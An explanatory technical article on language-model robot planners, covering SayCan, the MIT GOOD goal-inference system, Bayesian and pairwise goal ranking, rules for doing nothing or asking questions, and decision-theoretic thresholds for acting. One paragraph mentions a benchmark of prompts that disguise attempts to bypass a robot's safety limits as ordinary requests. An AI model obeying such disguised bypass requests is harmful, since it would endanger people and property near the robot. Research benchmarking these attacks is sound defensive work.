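# Language-model robot planners that rank possible human goals and can choose to do nothing

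## How a language model picks a robot's next action

A robot planner is the software that decides what a robot does next, such as walking to the fridge or picking up a bottle. Most robots need little planning because they repeat narrow, programmed routines or a person controls them remotely, as Parada (2026) points out in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. But a robot in a home has to handle requests that nobody programmed it for. Since about 2022, researchers have therefore tried using large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to choose the robot's next action.

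The appeal of using a language model for planning is its common sense. A traditional planning program treats the labels "key" and "object1" as interchangeable, whereas a language model is likely to infer that a key might open a door or a chest. *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* (Borro, Riddle and colleagues, 2025) gives this contrast as the reason for putting a language model inside a planner.

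Household requests are often vague as well as new. For example, a person in a kitchen might say they would like something refreshing when there is sparkling water in the closed fridge, a bowl of oranges on the counter, and the window is shut. Depending on what the person meant, the robot should bring the water, bring an orange, or open the window. Some planners assign a probability to each of several guesses about what the person wants, and let the robot do nothing when no guess fits. One such planner is GOOD, which Ma, Qu, Bobu and Hadfield-Menell have developed since 2024.

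The usual historical starting point is SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues introduced in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). At each step, SayCan ranks the robot's possible actions by multiplying the probability that the language model gives each action as the next step by the action's "affordance", an estimate of whether the robot can carry it out from where it is now. Suppose the water bottle is in a closed fridge, and the model gives "pour the water" 0.5 and "open the fridge" 0.3. If pouring has an affordance of 0.02 and opening the fridge has 0.9, the products are 0.01 and 0.27, so the robot opens the fridge. The affordance doesn't measure whether the person wants the action, so it can't stop the robot from doing something feasible but unwanted.

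### From a scene to a list of actions

An action list is the fixed set of named actions from which the language model must choose. Borro and colleagues build theirs in VirtualHome, a simulated household, by filling templates. Each template has a verb and one slot for each object the verb needs. Standing up needs no objects, picking up needs one, and putting something into something else needs two. Filling the last template with "salmon" and "microwave" gives the action of putting the salmon in the microwave. Each template also has preconditions, and the software lists only the actions whose preconditions currently hold.

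The simulated homes hold around 450 objects, so the list of possible actions can be long. In one published example prompt (the text that the model receives), the numbering runs to at least 400. The researchers worried that a small, cheap model would lose track of so many options, so they split the list into batches of 100, ask the model for the best action in each batch, and then ask it to choose among those. The prompt also contains the task, a rough plan that a language model drafted beforehand, and the steps the robot has already taken. The model replies with one numbered action. The software checks that the action's number and name match, applies the action, updates the scene and repeats the process.

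Other planners use much the same prompt. The prompt in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) includes the locations of objects and a worked example of the reply format. *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026), whose robots work with a partner, adds the messages the two have exchanged and drops the oldest ones to keep the text short.

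The language model outputs a phrase such as "pick up the bottle", which lower-level software has to turn into arm movements. Research on planning often assumes that this step works. Wang and colleagues, for example, assume that the robot executes every skill without error. Commercial systems also separate planning from movement. Byrne and Xia (2025), in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, describe a Google model that plans the task and then calls either a developer's own functions or a vision-language-action model, a network that converts camera images and an instruction into motion.

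The list of available actions can matter more than how well the model reasons about it. Borro and colleagues' planner succeeded in 2% of runs when asked to put an apple in the bin. The model usually had the robot pick up the apple, open the bin and then "drop" the apple, as a person might say. In the simulator, "drop" only empties the hand, and the robot has to use "put in" to get the apple into the bin. Deleting "drop" from the list raised success to 68%, and to 100% when the model also had a draft plan to follow. Since one extra verb can have such a large effect, whether the list includes an option to do nothing deserves the same attention.

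### What general language models can do with robots in late 2026

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a November test on ten simulated household and industrial tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but none put any laundry into the washing machine. Physical robots are harder to control. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) reports that the top language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark, taking about 30 minutes per completed task. It also reports that the best systems have improved several times faster since September than in the year before.

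Robots do better at narrow factory work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model on 10 November. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them with 96% success. DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. According to the same report, another model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

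Earlier tests by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also support that division of labour. Language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a result less favourable to action lists. On a two-armed robot, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 25% of the time when it chose among ready-made movements from text descriptions, and 90% of the time, on a harder test, when it worked from vision and controlled the motion directly. Limiting a robot to set movements can evidently make it much less capable. The household planners' lists are coarser, with entries such as "open the fridge", and unlike direct control, they let a person read every option before the robot moves.

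### Two prompts, one with a way to stay idle

In case the model finds nothing suitable on the list, Borro and colleagues tell it, "It is enough to pick the one you think is most likely." This is a forced choice, a prompt that makes the model pick an action even when none fits.

Forcing the model to choose an action is sensible in these experiments, because the task is known and a wrong move breaks nothing. The model also never has to judge when to stop. The simulator ends the run when the conditions for success or failure are met, when the plan reaches 20 actions, or when the model has given too many unusable answers. Even so, the results show that a forced choice can hide failure. Over ten household tasks, the planner completed an average of 69% of runs when it had a detailed draft plan to follow and 41% when it didn't. Every plan it produced was executable, so in the failed runs a watcher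 would have seen the robot move smoothly through valid steps towards the wrong result.

If the prompt includes the same instruction in the kitchen, where the person has asked for something refreshing, the model's weak preference for the water over the oranges is enough.

Wang and colleagues give their model five options: go to a location, pick up an object, put it down, open a container, and "Remain idle". The last option lets the model choose to do nothing, but the prompt has no rule for when it should, and also instructs it to complete the task in the fewest steps. "Remain idle" may be there to fill the leftover turns when a robot finishes a sub-task early, because the planner requires a set number of decisions for each sub-task.

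The main safeguard against uncertainty is separate from the list. The model scores each possible action, and the software keeps those above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using example missions with known answers, so that the remaining set contains the correct action with a probability the user chooses in advance. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot looks for a different sub-task to work on. If it finds none, it asks a person, who either picks the action or halts the operation. This method only addresses uncertainty about the next step towards a mission that has already been specified, such as moving a can to a particular location. It would not help a robot that had settled on the wrong mission, because that requires the planner to keep some record of its uncertainty about what the person wants.

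### Candidate goals and belief

A candidate goal is one hypothesis, written in ordinary language, about what the person wants: "the person wants a cold drink", say, or "the person wants a piece of fruit". The robot's belief is the set of probabilities that it assigns to its candidate goals. Bayes' rule describes how the belief should change when the robot observes something new. For a goal g and an observation o,

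P(g | o) = P(o | g) × P(g) / P(o)

P(g) is the probability of goal g before observation o, and P(o | g) is how likely the observation would be if the goal were true. P(o) is the sum of P(o | g) × P(g) over all candidate goals. Dividing by P(o) makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the robot starts at 60% for the drink and 40% for the fruit, and the person then reaches for a glass. People who want a drink might reach for a glass half the time, and people who want fruit one time in ten. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching rate gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for the drink and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for the fruit. Dividing each by their sum, 0.34, gives 88% for the drink and 12% for the fruit.

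Now suppose the person walks to the window instead. This is unlikely under either goal, perhaps 2% if the person wants a drink and 1% if they want fruit. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of 60% and 40% gives 0.012 and 0.004, and dividing each by their sum raises the robot's confidence in the drink from 60% to 75%. Its confidence rises on evidence that fits neither goal because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, even if the person wants something else, such as fresh air.

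One remedy is to add an unspecified goal, an extra hypothesis meaning "none of the listed goals". If it starts at 10%, taken proportionally from the other two, and a walk to the window has a 30% chance under it, the same observation leaves the drink at 24%, the fruit at 8% and the unspecified goal at 68%. The input probabilities are uncertain. Nobody has measured how often thirsty people walk to windows, and a planner of this kind typically asks a language model to estimate such figures.

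### Four ways of not acting

A robot that assigns a 68% probability to "none of the listed goals" has a reason to hold back, which it can do in more than one way.

Taking no action means that the robot leaves the world as it is for this turn. The planner weighs this option in the same way as fetching the water. The choice lasts only one turn, and by the next the person may have opened the window, which would show the robot what they wanted. The value of waiting depends on what the robot could learn, but if the person really was thirsty, waiting delays their water.

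Asking a clarifying question is a different choice, since it interrupts the person in order to narrow down the goal. Seo and colleagues build that price into their planner by treating a message as one more action to score:

score = likelihood × gain − λ × cost

Likelihood is the estimated probability that the assumptions behind the action are true, gain is how far the action would advance the goal if they are, and λ is the weight given to cost. The cost of a movement grows with distance, and the cost of a message grows with its length. The formula treats every action as either a movement or a message, so it can compare asking with moving but doesn't include standing still as an option.

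When a person tells a robot to do something harmful, such as pour boiling water over the cat, the robot should refuse even though it understands what the person wants. Tests of refusal therefore don't measure how well a robot handles uncertainty about a person's goal. DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak benchmark, according to 凤凰网科技, consists of hundreds of prompts that disguise attempts to bypass a robot's safety limits as normal requests. A robot could resist all of them and still misjudge what someone wants, for example by insisting on giving a glass of water to a person who wanted the window open.

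An emergency stop bypasses the planner. A person hits a button or a sensor trips, and the machine brakes or cuts power to its motors whatever the language model has chosen. In Wang and colleagues' system, a person can halt the operation when the robot asks for help, but it asks only if the software detects its own uncertainty. An emergency stop can also halt the robot mid-movement, for example with a full glass tilted over the counter, and the robot normally stays stopped until someone resets it.

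## The published design with ranked goals and a no-action rule

GOOD, short for "Goals from Open-ended Dialogue", comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its developers presented it at a robotics workshop in 2024, and Ma wrote it up as a master's thesis in February 2025. Designers can't list every possible goal in advance, so GOOD has a language model write candidate goals as the person talks. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot gathering ingredients for a cake. One person needs gluten-free flour, another wants strawberries, and the robot has to learn these preferences during the conversation.

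In *Humility by Design* (2025), a profile published by the funder Schmidt Sciences, Hadfield-Menell, who supervised the thesis, complains that current AI systems "jump to conclusions about what you want and then follow through". According to Schmidt Sciences, GOOD acts only once it has reduced its uncertainty about the person's goals. Whether it waits until then depends on a few details of the algorithm, which changed considerably between the first version and the May 2026 version.

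### One round of conversation

In the first version, each round has eight steps:

1. A language model writes a question for the person, using a description of the task, the conversation so far and the current state of the task.
2. The person answers. In the experiments, a language model plays the person from a written profile.
3. The software scores the answer under every hypothesis on the goal list, including the unspecified goal.
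4. If the unspecified goal ranks first, a language model proposes new candidate goals.
5. A language model removes goals that look irrelevant or unsafe. The software also drops a goal that has ranked last for more than a set number of rounds.
6. The software scores the same answer again, over the revised list.
7. If the unspecified goal still ranks first, the robot takes no action. Otherwise the planner receives the top-k goals, meaning the k most probable candidate goals, and chooses a sequence of actions.
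8. The software checks whether the person has declared the task finished. If not, it starts another round, up to a limit of 20.

The goal list starts with only the unspecified goal, so that goal ranks first and the person's first answer always leads to new candidate goals.

The robot asks a question in every round, whether or not it acted in the round before. Taking no action therefore uses up only one turn, and the robot soon gets another sentence to learn from. But the robot also never decides whether a question is worth the interruption. Ma and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding "continue the conversation" to the list of actions the robot can choose from.

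Step 5 combines judging whether a goal is likely with judging whether it is safe, and the two are better kept separate. If a person wants the robot to leave a gas ring burning overnight to warm the kitchen, the model may delete that goal as unsafe. The robot then ranks the remaining goals and may act on a harmless one that the person never had, instead of refusing the request.

### Scoring an answer by role-play

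To update its belief, the robot needs P(u | g), the probability that a person with goal g would say the sentence u. Earlier systems often calculated this with a formula that assumes people are more likely to choose words or movements that better serve their goal, with some random error. Ma and colleagues consider this assumption too simple, because people can be biased, short-sighted or unaware of what they want. They instead estimate the probability using what a language model has learned about how people talk.

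The software prompts the model with "Role-play as a person who wants g", with one candidate goal in place of g, followed by the conversation. It then reads the probability the model assigns to the words the person actually said, without having the model generate any text. The model gives a probability for each token, a word or piece of a word, based on the tokens before it, and the software combines these into a score for the whole sentence. If a sentence had three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.04, its score would be 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.0002. Real sentences are longer and their scores much smaller, so the software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying.

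This scoring requires the probabilities of words the model didn't output, which commercial providers usually withhold. The team therefore used Llama 3 8B, a small model that anyone can download, for scoring, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for conversation and planning.

Two equations turn the scores into a belief. The first is Bayes' rule as before, with the person's sentence u as the observation and the sum over every goal ĝ on the list written out:

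P(g | u) = P(u | g) × P(g) / Σ P(u | ĝ) × P(ĝ)

The second defines the likelihood. Here π(u, g) is the language model's score for sentence u when it plays someone with goal g:

P(u | g) = π(u, g) / Σ π(u, ĝ)

The denominator of the second equation is the same number for every goal. Call it Z. Putting the second equation into the first gives

P(g | u) = [π(u, g) / Z] × P(g) / Σ [π(u, ĝ) / Z] × P(ĝ)

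Every term above and below the line contains 1/Z, so it cancels:

P(g | u) = π(u, g) × P(g) / Σ π(u, ĝ) × P(ĝ)

Z therefore cancels, so dividing by it doesn't change the belief. This makes it harmless that the second equation, strictly speaking, doesn't define a likelihood. For a fixed goal, the probabilities of all the sentences a person might say should add up to one. The equation instead makes the scores of all the goals add up to one for a single sentence.

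The starting probabilities P(g) matter more. In the published pseudocode, the update step takes in the goal list, the latest question and answer, and the transcript, but not the probabilities from the previous round. The software converts the scores directly into probabilities, which amounts to giving every hypothesis the same starting probability in every round. Earlier statements can still influence the result because the model sees the transcript while it role-plays, but the software doesn't count them again as evidence. If a person first says that they avoid caffeine and then asks for "something cold", the model may give the second statement the same probability whether it is playing someone who wants iced tea or someone who wants lemonade. The two goals would then come out equally likely, even though the first statement makes iced tea very unlikely.

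### How the unspecified goal works

A score of 0.0002 means little on its own, because any particular sentence is improbable, so the software compares it with the score for the unspecified goal. The prompt for that goal has the model role-play a person without naming what the person wants, so the score shows roughly how likely people in general are to say the sentence. A good candidate goal should score higher. For example, someone who wants cocoa is more likely than the average person to say "I'd like something sweet". But if the person says "I'd like something refreshing" and the list contains only cocoa and noodles, the unspecified goal should score higher than either, and the robot can detect that its list is missing something.

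The table works through this case, which Ma and colleagues describe without numbers. All the numbers in the table are invented, and every hypothesis starts with the same probability.

| Hypothesis | Score for "I'd like something refreshing" | Belief at first scoring | Belief at second scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocoa | 0.0002 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Noodles | 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Unspecified goal | 0.0010 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
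| Lemonade | 0.0040 | not yet listed | 0.48 |
| Iced tea | 0.0030 | not yet listed | 0.36 |

In the first scoring, the three scores add up to 0.0013, and the unspecified goal's share is 0.0010 / 0.0013 = 0.77. That goal ranks first, so the software prompts a language model for new goals, and the model generates lemonade and iced tea. If the removal step removes nothing, the five scores add up to 0.0083. Lemonade's share is 0.0040 / 0.0083 = 0.48, iced tea's is 0.36, and the robot acts.

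The planner receives two goals, lemonade and iced tea, ranked by probability. Passing on several goals lets the planner look for an action that serves more than one. Fetching a glass of ice would help with either drink, and the two goals have a combined probability of 84%. If the planner received only the lemonade goal, it might start squeezing lemons, which would be wasted effort more than half the time.

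This version uses the unspecified goal twice. At the first scoring, it determines whether to spend money and time asking a language model for more goals. At the second, it determines whether the robot moves. The first use has little downside, since including the unspecified goal barely lowered accuracy when the team tested the scoring on multiple-choice questions, but the second use is harder.

### The gap in the no-action rule

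The no-action rule depends only on which hypothesis ranks first, regardless of how probable it is. In the earlier kitchen example, the robot might assign a probability of 0.26 to bringing the sparkling water, 0.26 to bringing an orange, 0.26 to opening the window and 0.22 to the unspecified goal. A listed goal ranks first, so the robot would act. If these probabilities are right, whichever of the three goals it serves will be wrong 74% of the time. Unlike lemonade and iced tea, these goals also share no useful first step.

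Ma and colleagues say they want the robot to act on goals about which it is "extremely certain", but the rule doesn't require that certainty. A simple way to require it would be to set a minimum probability for the leading goal, say 0.8, which would have stopped the robot in both the 0.26 example and the lemonade example.

The rule is even weaker than the example suggests, because of what it means to beat the unspecified goal. If the generic role-play gives a fair estimate of P(u), how often people in general would say the sentence, Bayes' rule can be rearranged as

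P(g | u) / P(g) = P(u | g) / P(u)

A goal beats the unspecified goal when the right-hand side is above one, which happens whenever the sentence makes the goal more probable, even if it remains improbable. Suppose 2% of people in a kitchen want lemonade, and they are four times as likely as people in general to ask for something refreshing, as in the table. After hearing the sentence, the robot should put lemonade at 8%, which is enough for it to act under GOOD's rule.

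The table shows 48% for lemonade because all five hypotheses started with equal probability. The unspecified goal, which stands for everything else a person might want, arguably deserves a much higher starting probability. Suppose it started at 90% and the four listed goals split the rest evenly. With the same words from the person and the same scores, it would end at 83% and lemonade at 9%, so the robot would take no action.

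The order of the steps also makes inaction less likely. When the unspecified goal wins the first scoring, a language model reads the conversation and writes new goals to fit what the person just said. The software then scores those goals on the same sentence, which gives them an advantage without any new evidence. At the extreme, the model could propose "the person wants something refreshing". Someone with that goal would be very likely to say "I'd like something refreshing", so the goal would easily win, though it doesn't specify what the robot should fetch. The robot takes no action only if none of the new goals beats the unspecified goal. That is probably rare, but confirming it would require counting "no action" outcomes in real runs.

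The published description of the planner includes the no-action rule, but the pseudocode doesn't. The pseudocode sorts all the hypotheses and always sends the top k to the planner. Anyone rebuilding GOOD from the pseudocode alone would leave out the safeguard.

### What the simulated robot can do, and undo

The team tested the first version on a grocery-shopping program and on a robot in AI2-THOR, a simulated home. The shopping program can search the shop's stock, add an item to the basket, remove one, or buy the basket. Every mistake is easy to fix until the program buys the basket.

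The no-action rule treats actions that can be undone the same as actions that can't. The robot's possible actions are Open, Close, Pickup, Put, Push, Pull, Toggle On/Off, Fill/Empty, Slice, Cook, Break and Dirty/Clean. A real robot could close a drawer it had wrongly opened, but it couldn't put a broken plate or a sliced loaf back together. Under the rule, a goal that ranks first by a small margin is enough for the robot to break an object, just as it is enough for the robot to open one.

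A language model first names the objects that seem relevant to the robot's top guesses about the person's goal. The software then lists what the robot can do with those objects, and a second call to the language model arranges some of these actions into a plan. If the leading goal is wrong, the list will be skewed toward that goal. For example, a robot that ranks lemonade first may list actions for the lemons, the knife and the glass, but none for the window. Borro and colleagues' planner instead listed every action whose preconditions held, so its lists were long but did not depend on a guess about the goal.

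Some actions also include others. Before picking up an object, the robot opens whatever the object is inside, and before putting one down, it opens the destination. Someone who read "Pickup" on the list would therefore not know that the robot was also going to open the fridge. The robot moves by teleporting to a spot within reach of the next object.

The robot carries out its plan one action at a time. If an action fails, the software undoes the plan and requests a new one. AI2-THOR has no undo command, so the software resets the whole simulated home to its starting state and replays every action from the plans that had succeeded. For example, the robot might slice a loaf and then fail to pick up a slice because it is still holding the knife. The undo would make the loaf whole again.

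This is a reasonable way to keep an experiment running, but a home has no equivalent. It also addresses a different problem from the no-action rule. The software triggers an undo when the simulator can't carry out an action, whether or not the person wanted it. If the robot slices a loaf that the person was saving for guests, the software records the slicing as a successful action and repeats it after every later reset.

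### Ranking goals by pairwise comparison

The team published a redesigned GOOD in August 2025 and revised it in May 2026. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) places the method within the theory of assistance games, in which a robot helps a person whose goal it can't observe directly. Because people often want several things at once, each candidate is now a list of up to eight wants, called a goal set. A shopper might want ingredients for a vanilla cake for 12 people and also want to avoid dairy. The unspecified goal remains under the name "Baseline", a permanent candidate that stands for any goal set not yet listed.

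The published design no longer uses role-play scoring. Instead, the software shows a language model the conversation and two goal sets, and asks which better represents what the person wants. The model can choose either one, or answer that the two are equally likely or equally unlikely. If one is the Baseline goal, the prompt tells the model to choose it when the other set is unlikely. Because the software uses only the model's answer, not the probabilities behind it, it can work with commercial models. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini.

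A clear choice adds two points to the winning set's win score and two to the losing set's loss score. An answer of "equally likely" adds one win point to both sets, and "equally unlikely" adds one loss point to both. The software compares only a 30% sample of the possible pairs each time. In the pseudocode as written, the scores carry over from one round to the next.

The software then estimates each set's "true" win rate with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate between 0 and 1. The distribution has two parameters:

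α = win score + 1

β = loss score + 1

Before any comparisons, both are 1, which treats every possible win rate as equally plausible. The mean and the variance, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, are

mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / [(α + β)² × (α + β + 1)]

The software counts a goal set as certain when the mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is no more than 0.02. It lists all other sets as uncertain.

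| Clear wins | Clear losses | α | β | Mean | Variance | Certain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.083 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.020 | No |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.012 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0.700 | 0.019 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 15 | 3 | 0.833 | 0.007 | No |
| 8 | 1 | 17 | 3 | 0.850 | 0.006 | Yes |

A goal set with no losses needs three wins for its mean to reach the 0.85 threshold. With one loss it needs eight wins, and with two losses it needs 14. Eight wins and one loss give a mean of exactly 0.85, which passes in the pseudocode. However, Ma and colleagues write in the text that the mean must exceed the threshold, and under that rule the set would need a ninth win.

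This rule is stricter than the old one, which let a goal set qualify by being slightly ahead of the others in one round. A set now has to win repeatedly, and one loss sets it back a long way. In a short conversation, a set that loses once may never recover, so the robot will keep asking about it instead of acting on it.

Counting a clear win as two points makes the test easier to pass than the word "certain" suggests. If a clear win counted for one point, a goal set would need five straight wins instead of three. The three wins also may not be separate pieces of evidence, because the same model gives all the verdicts, largely from the same transcript, and the team set GPT-4.1-mini to vary its answers as little as possible. If the model misreads a sentence once, it will probably misread it in the next comparison too.

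The variance threshold has no effect at these settings, because any goal set that passes the test on the mean also passes the test on the variance. β is always at least 1, so a mean of 0.85 requires α to be at least 5.67. The variance is then at most about 0.017, which is under the limit.

### What a win rate leaves out

In the first version, the probabilities added up to one, so two rival goals couldn't both be probable. Win rates don't have to add up to one. This is an improvement for compatible goals, since the planner can be certain that a shopper wants both a vanilla cake and no dairy. But it brings back the old problem when the goals are alternatives, because several can count as certain when the person wants only one. Suppose the list holds six different drinks, the person wants one of them, and the model judges every pair equally likely. Once each drink has been compared with the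 other five, it has five win points and no loss points. Its mean is 6/7, or 0.857, so all six drinks count as certain. Probabilities that added up to one would have given each drink about 17%.

A goal set's win rate also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. If the person actually wants the window open, a lemonade goal set might still beat cocoa, noodles and soup, because lemonade at least suits a hot room. After those three wins, the planner would treat lemonade as certain. A comparison with the Baseline goal, which represents "none of these", should prevent this, but the software may not make it. When it samples 30% of the pairs at random, it skips any particular pair about 70% of the time. The new version can therefore accept a goal set without comparing it with the Baseline goal, whereas the first version scored the unspecified goal alongside every candidate in every round.

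Ma and colleagues also tested a simpler variant without scores or thresholds. In it, a language model reads the whole list and returns the single most likely goal set, or the Baseline goal if nothing else matches. The planner's prompt then describes that choice as the goal set "we are most certain about". As in the first version, a goal set only has to rank first to be described this way, but this variant produces no probability that someone could check afterwards.

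### From doing nothing to asking

The planner in the 2026 version can choose to "have dialogue" with the person by asking a question, which the thesis had left for future work. It receives the certain and the uncertain goal sets separately, with the mean and variance of each. Its prompt instructs it to act only on the certain goals and to ask about the others if that would help. In the kitchen, it could fetch a glass for a person who certainly wants a drink and ask which drink they would like. The old rule applied to the whole round, so the robot either acted on its best guesses or stayed still.

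The planner can also choose "confirm", which checks with the person that the result matches what they wanted. How much this protects them depends on the task. The shopping program is supposed to confirm before it buys the items in the basket, when they can all still be put back. The household robot asks whether the actions it has already taken are what the person wanted, which is too late to prevent the damage if one of those actions was Break.

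In the first version, "no action" meant that none of the listed goals fitted. In the 2026 robot's prompt, it is only for wants that none of the possible actions can satisfy, and the general prompt also requires that more conversation wouldn't help. An example would be asking a robot that can't leave the kitchen to mow the lawn. If the robot is only unsure what the person wants, or if the Baseline goal ranks first, its instructions are to have a dialogue.

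The safeguard has also moved from the software to the prompt. In the first version, as Ma and colleagues describe it, the planner could not override the ranking when the unspecified goal came first. In the 2026 version, the thresholds only determine which heading a goal set appears under in the prompt. If no set qualifies as certain, the list of certain goals is empty, but the action list still contains Slice and Cook, and the language model avoids them only if it follows an instruction in the prompt. At the start of a task, the planner makes its first choice before the software has ranked any goals. A simple check that removes physical actions from the list whenever no goal set is certain would let the software block them again, while still allowing the planner to ask questions.

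Another line in the prompt, "avoid many exact same actions taken in a row", may work against restraint. It is probably meant to keep the robot from getting stuck in a loop. But "no action" and "have dialogue" are actions too, so the line also directs a robot that has rightly waited or asked several times in a row to try something else.

Waiting is also less useful to the robot than it was in the first version, where a turn without action led to another question and so to new evidence. In the 2026 version, the pseudocode updates the ranking of goals only if the last action was dialogue. If the person gets up and opens the window during a silent turn, the ranking stays the same until somebody speaks. If the person is on the phone when the robot becomes unsure what they want, the robot could learn a good deal by watching for a minute, but its instructions are to interrupt the call and ask.

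## Theory of when doing nothing is the best choice

The first version of GOOD acts whenever a listed goal ranks first, and the second relies on a fixed win rate. Neither rule accounts for how bad a mistake would be, so neither requires more confidence for slicing a loaf than for fetching a glass. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, gives a way to calculate how much confidence each action needs.

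### The break-even probability

Suppose an action gains b if the robot has guessed the person's goal correctly and loses c if it has guessed wrongly, while doing nothing neither gains nor loses anything. If the guess is right with probability p, the expected value of acting, meaning its average result over many such cases, is

p × b − (1 − p) × c

Acting beats doing nothing when this value is above zero. Moving the terms without p to the other side gives p × (b + c) > c, and therefore

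p > c / (b + c)

If squeezing lemons gains 2 when the person wants lemonade and loses 3 otherwise, the robot should be more than 60% sure they want it before it starts. If slicing a loaf gains 1 when the person wants it sliced and loses 9 otherwise, the threshold is 90%. If fetching a glass gains 1 when the person wants it and loses 0.5 otherwise, the threshold is about 33%. A single threshold for every action, such as 80%, would stop the robot from fetching some glasses it should fetch and let it slice some loaves it should leave alone.

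Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a similar choice in pattern recognition. A program that reads handwritten digits, for example, can name the digit or "reject" the image and leave it to a person. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule simply. If the penalty is 1 for an error and r for a rejection, the program should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − r. When r = 0.2, that probability must exceed 80%.

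Chow's rule and the robot's threshold are the same rule in different units. Compared with the correct action, doing nothing is worse by b and the wrong action is worse by b + c. Dividing both losses by b + c sets the loss from an error to 1 and the loss from a rejection to b / (b + c). Chow's threshold is then 1 − b / (b + c), which equals the robot's threshold, c / (b + c).

The program's choice depends only on whether the probability is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, it makes the same choice whether the probability is 88% or 96%. A household robot could therefore work with rough probabilities, as long as they aren't close to the threshold.

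### Several goals at once

An action can suit more than one goal. To value it, the robot multiplies its payoff under each goal by the probability of that goal and adds up the results:

value of action a = Σ P(g) × U(a, g)

U(a, g) is the payoff of action a if the person's goal is g. The table applies this to the earlier belief about lemonade and iced tea, with illustrative payoffs.

| Action | Lemonade (0.48) | Iced tea (0.36) | Anything else (0.16) | Expected value |
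|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze lemons | +2 | −3 | −3 | −0.60 |
| Brew tea | −3 | +2 | −3 | −1.20 |
| Fetch a glass | +1 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.76 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lemonade is the most likely goal, but squeezing lemons is worse than doing nothing. Fetching a glass is the best choice, even though it is not the ideal response to any one goal. Fetching a glass would have the same value if lemonade and iced tea were each 42% likely. A robot that waits for one goal to become clear would therefore miss chances to help.

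*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares averaging over goals with a simpler method that picks one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and follows the best plan for it. In a game with doors, keys and gems, the quickest route to the most likely goal sometimes made another likely goal unreachable, while averaging kept both reachable. But averaging can't correct a mistaken belief about the goals. It failed in one problem where the program had inferred the goals wrongly, while random picking sometimes happened to help.

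The result also depends on which harms the payoffs include. *NOPA* (2023), a model of a home assistant, values an action as the probability that it satisfies the person's goal, minus a penalty for carrying it out. That penalty could cover the time and energy of slicing, but unless the designer also includes the harm of ruining the loaf, the robot will slice too readily.

### What a question is worth

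A clarifying question earns nothing by itself, but the answer can lead to a better action. If the answer will reveal the goal for certain and the interruption costs k, the value of asking is

Σ P(g) × (best payoff under g) − k

In the kitchen example, the robot would squeeze lemons if the person answered "lemonade", brew tea if they answered "iced tea", and otherwise do nothing. Asking is therefore worth 0.48 × 2 + 0.36 × 2 + 0.16 × 0 − k, or 1.68 − k. It is better than fetching a glass if k is below 0.92, and better than doing nothing if k is below 1.68. If the person is on a phone call and k is 1.2, the robot should fetch the glass without asking.

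The wording of the question also matters, because an answer is useful only to the extent that it changes what the robot does. The answer to "Would you like a drink?" shows whether the person wants one of the two drinks, but not which one. The robot would fetch a glass after "yes" and do nothing after "no", which is worth 0.84 before subtracting the penalty for asking. That is only 0.08 more than fetching the glass without asking.

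A robot can get the same information by watching the person, without interrupting. If the person's next move will reveal the goal and the delay does less harm than a question would, waiting is better than asking. The table's value of zero for doing nothing is therefore too low for a robot that learns by watching, but it is about right for GOOD's 2026 version, which doesn't update its ranking of goals during a silent turn.

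Averaging over possible goals can miss the benefit of asking the person what they want. Hindsight optimization, a common shortcut, values each action as if the robot will learn the goal immediately afterwards, so it assigns no benefit to asking.

### Assistance games

The calculations above cover a single decision, but helping someone usually takes many. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes the longer interaction as a "hidden-goal" decision process. The person starts with a goal that the assistant can't see. The two take turns, the assistant observes everything the person does, and both receive the same rewards. The assistant can usually choose "noop", which means giving no help that turn, and it should do so when no other action would be more useful to the person. Later models also include this option. In *More Than Irrational* (2025),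 for example, an assistant can suggest an action, remind the person of something they observed earlier, or choose "DoNothing".

Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best strategy is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The proof uses cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. In ordinary tasks, the person's first few actions often reveal the goal even if the assistant does nothing, so Fern and colleagues expect assistants that look only a step or two ahead to do well.

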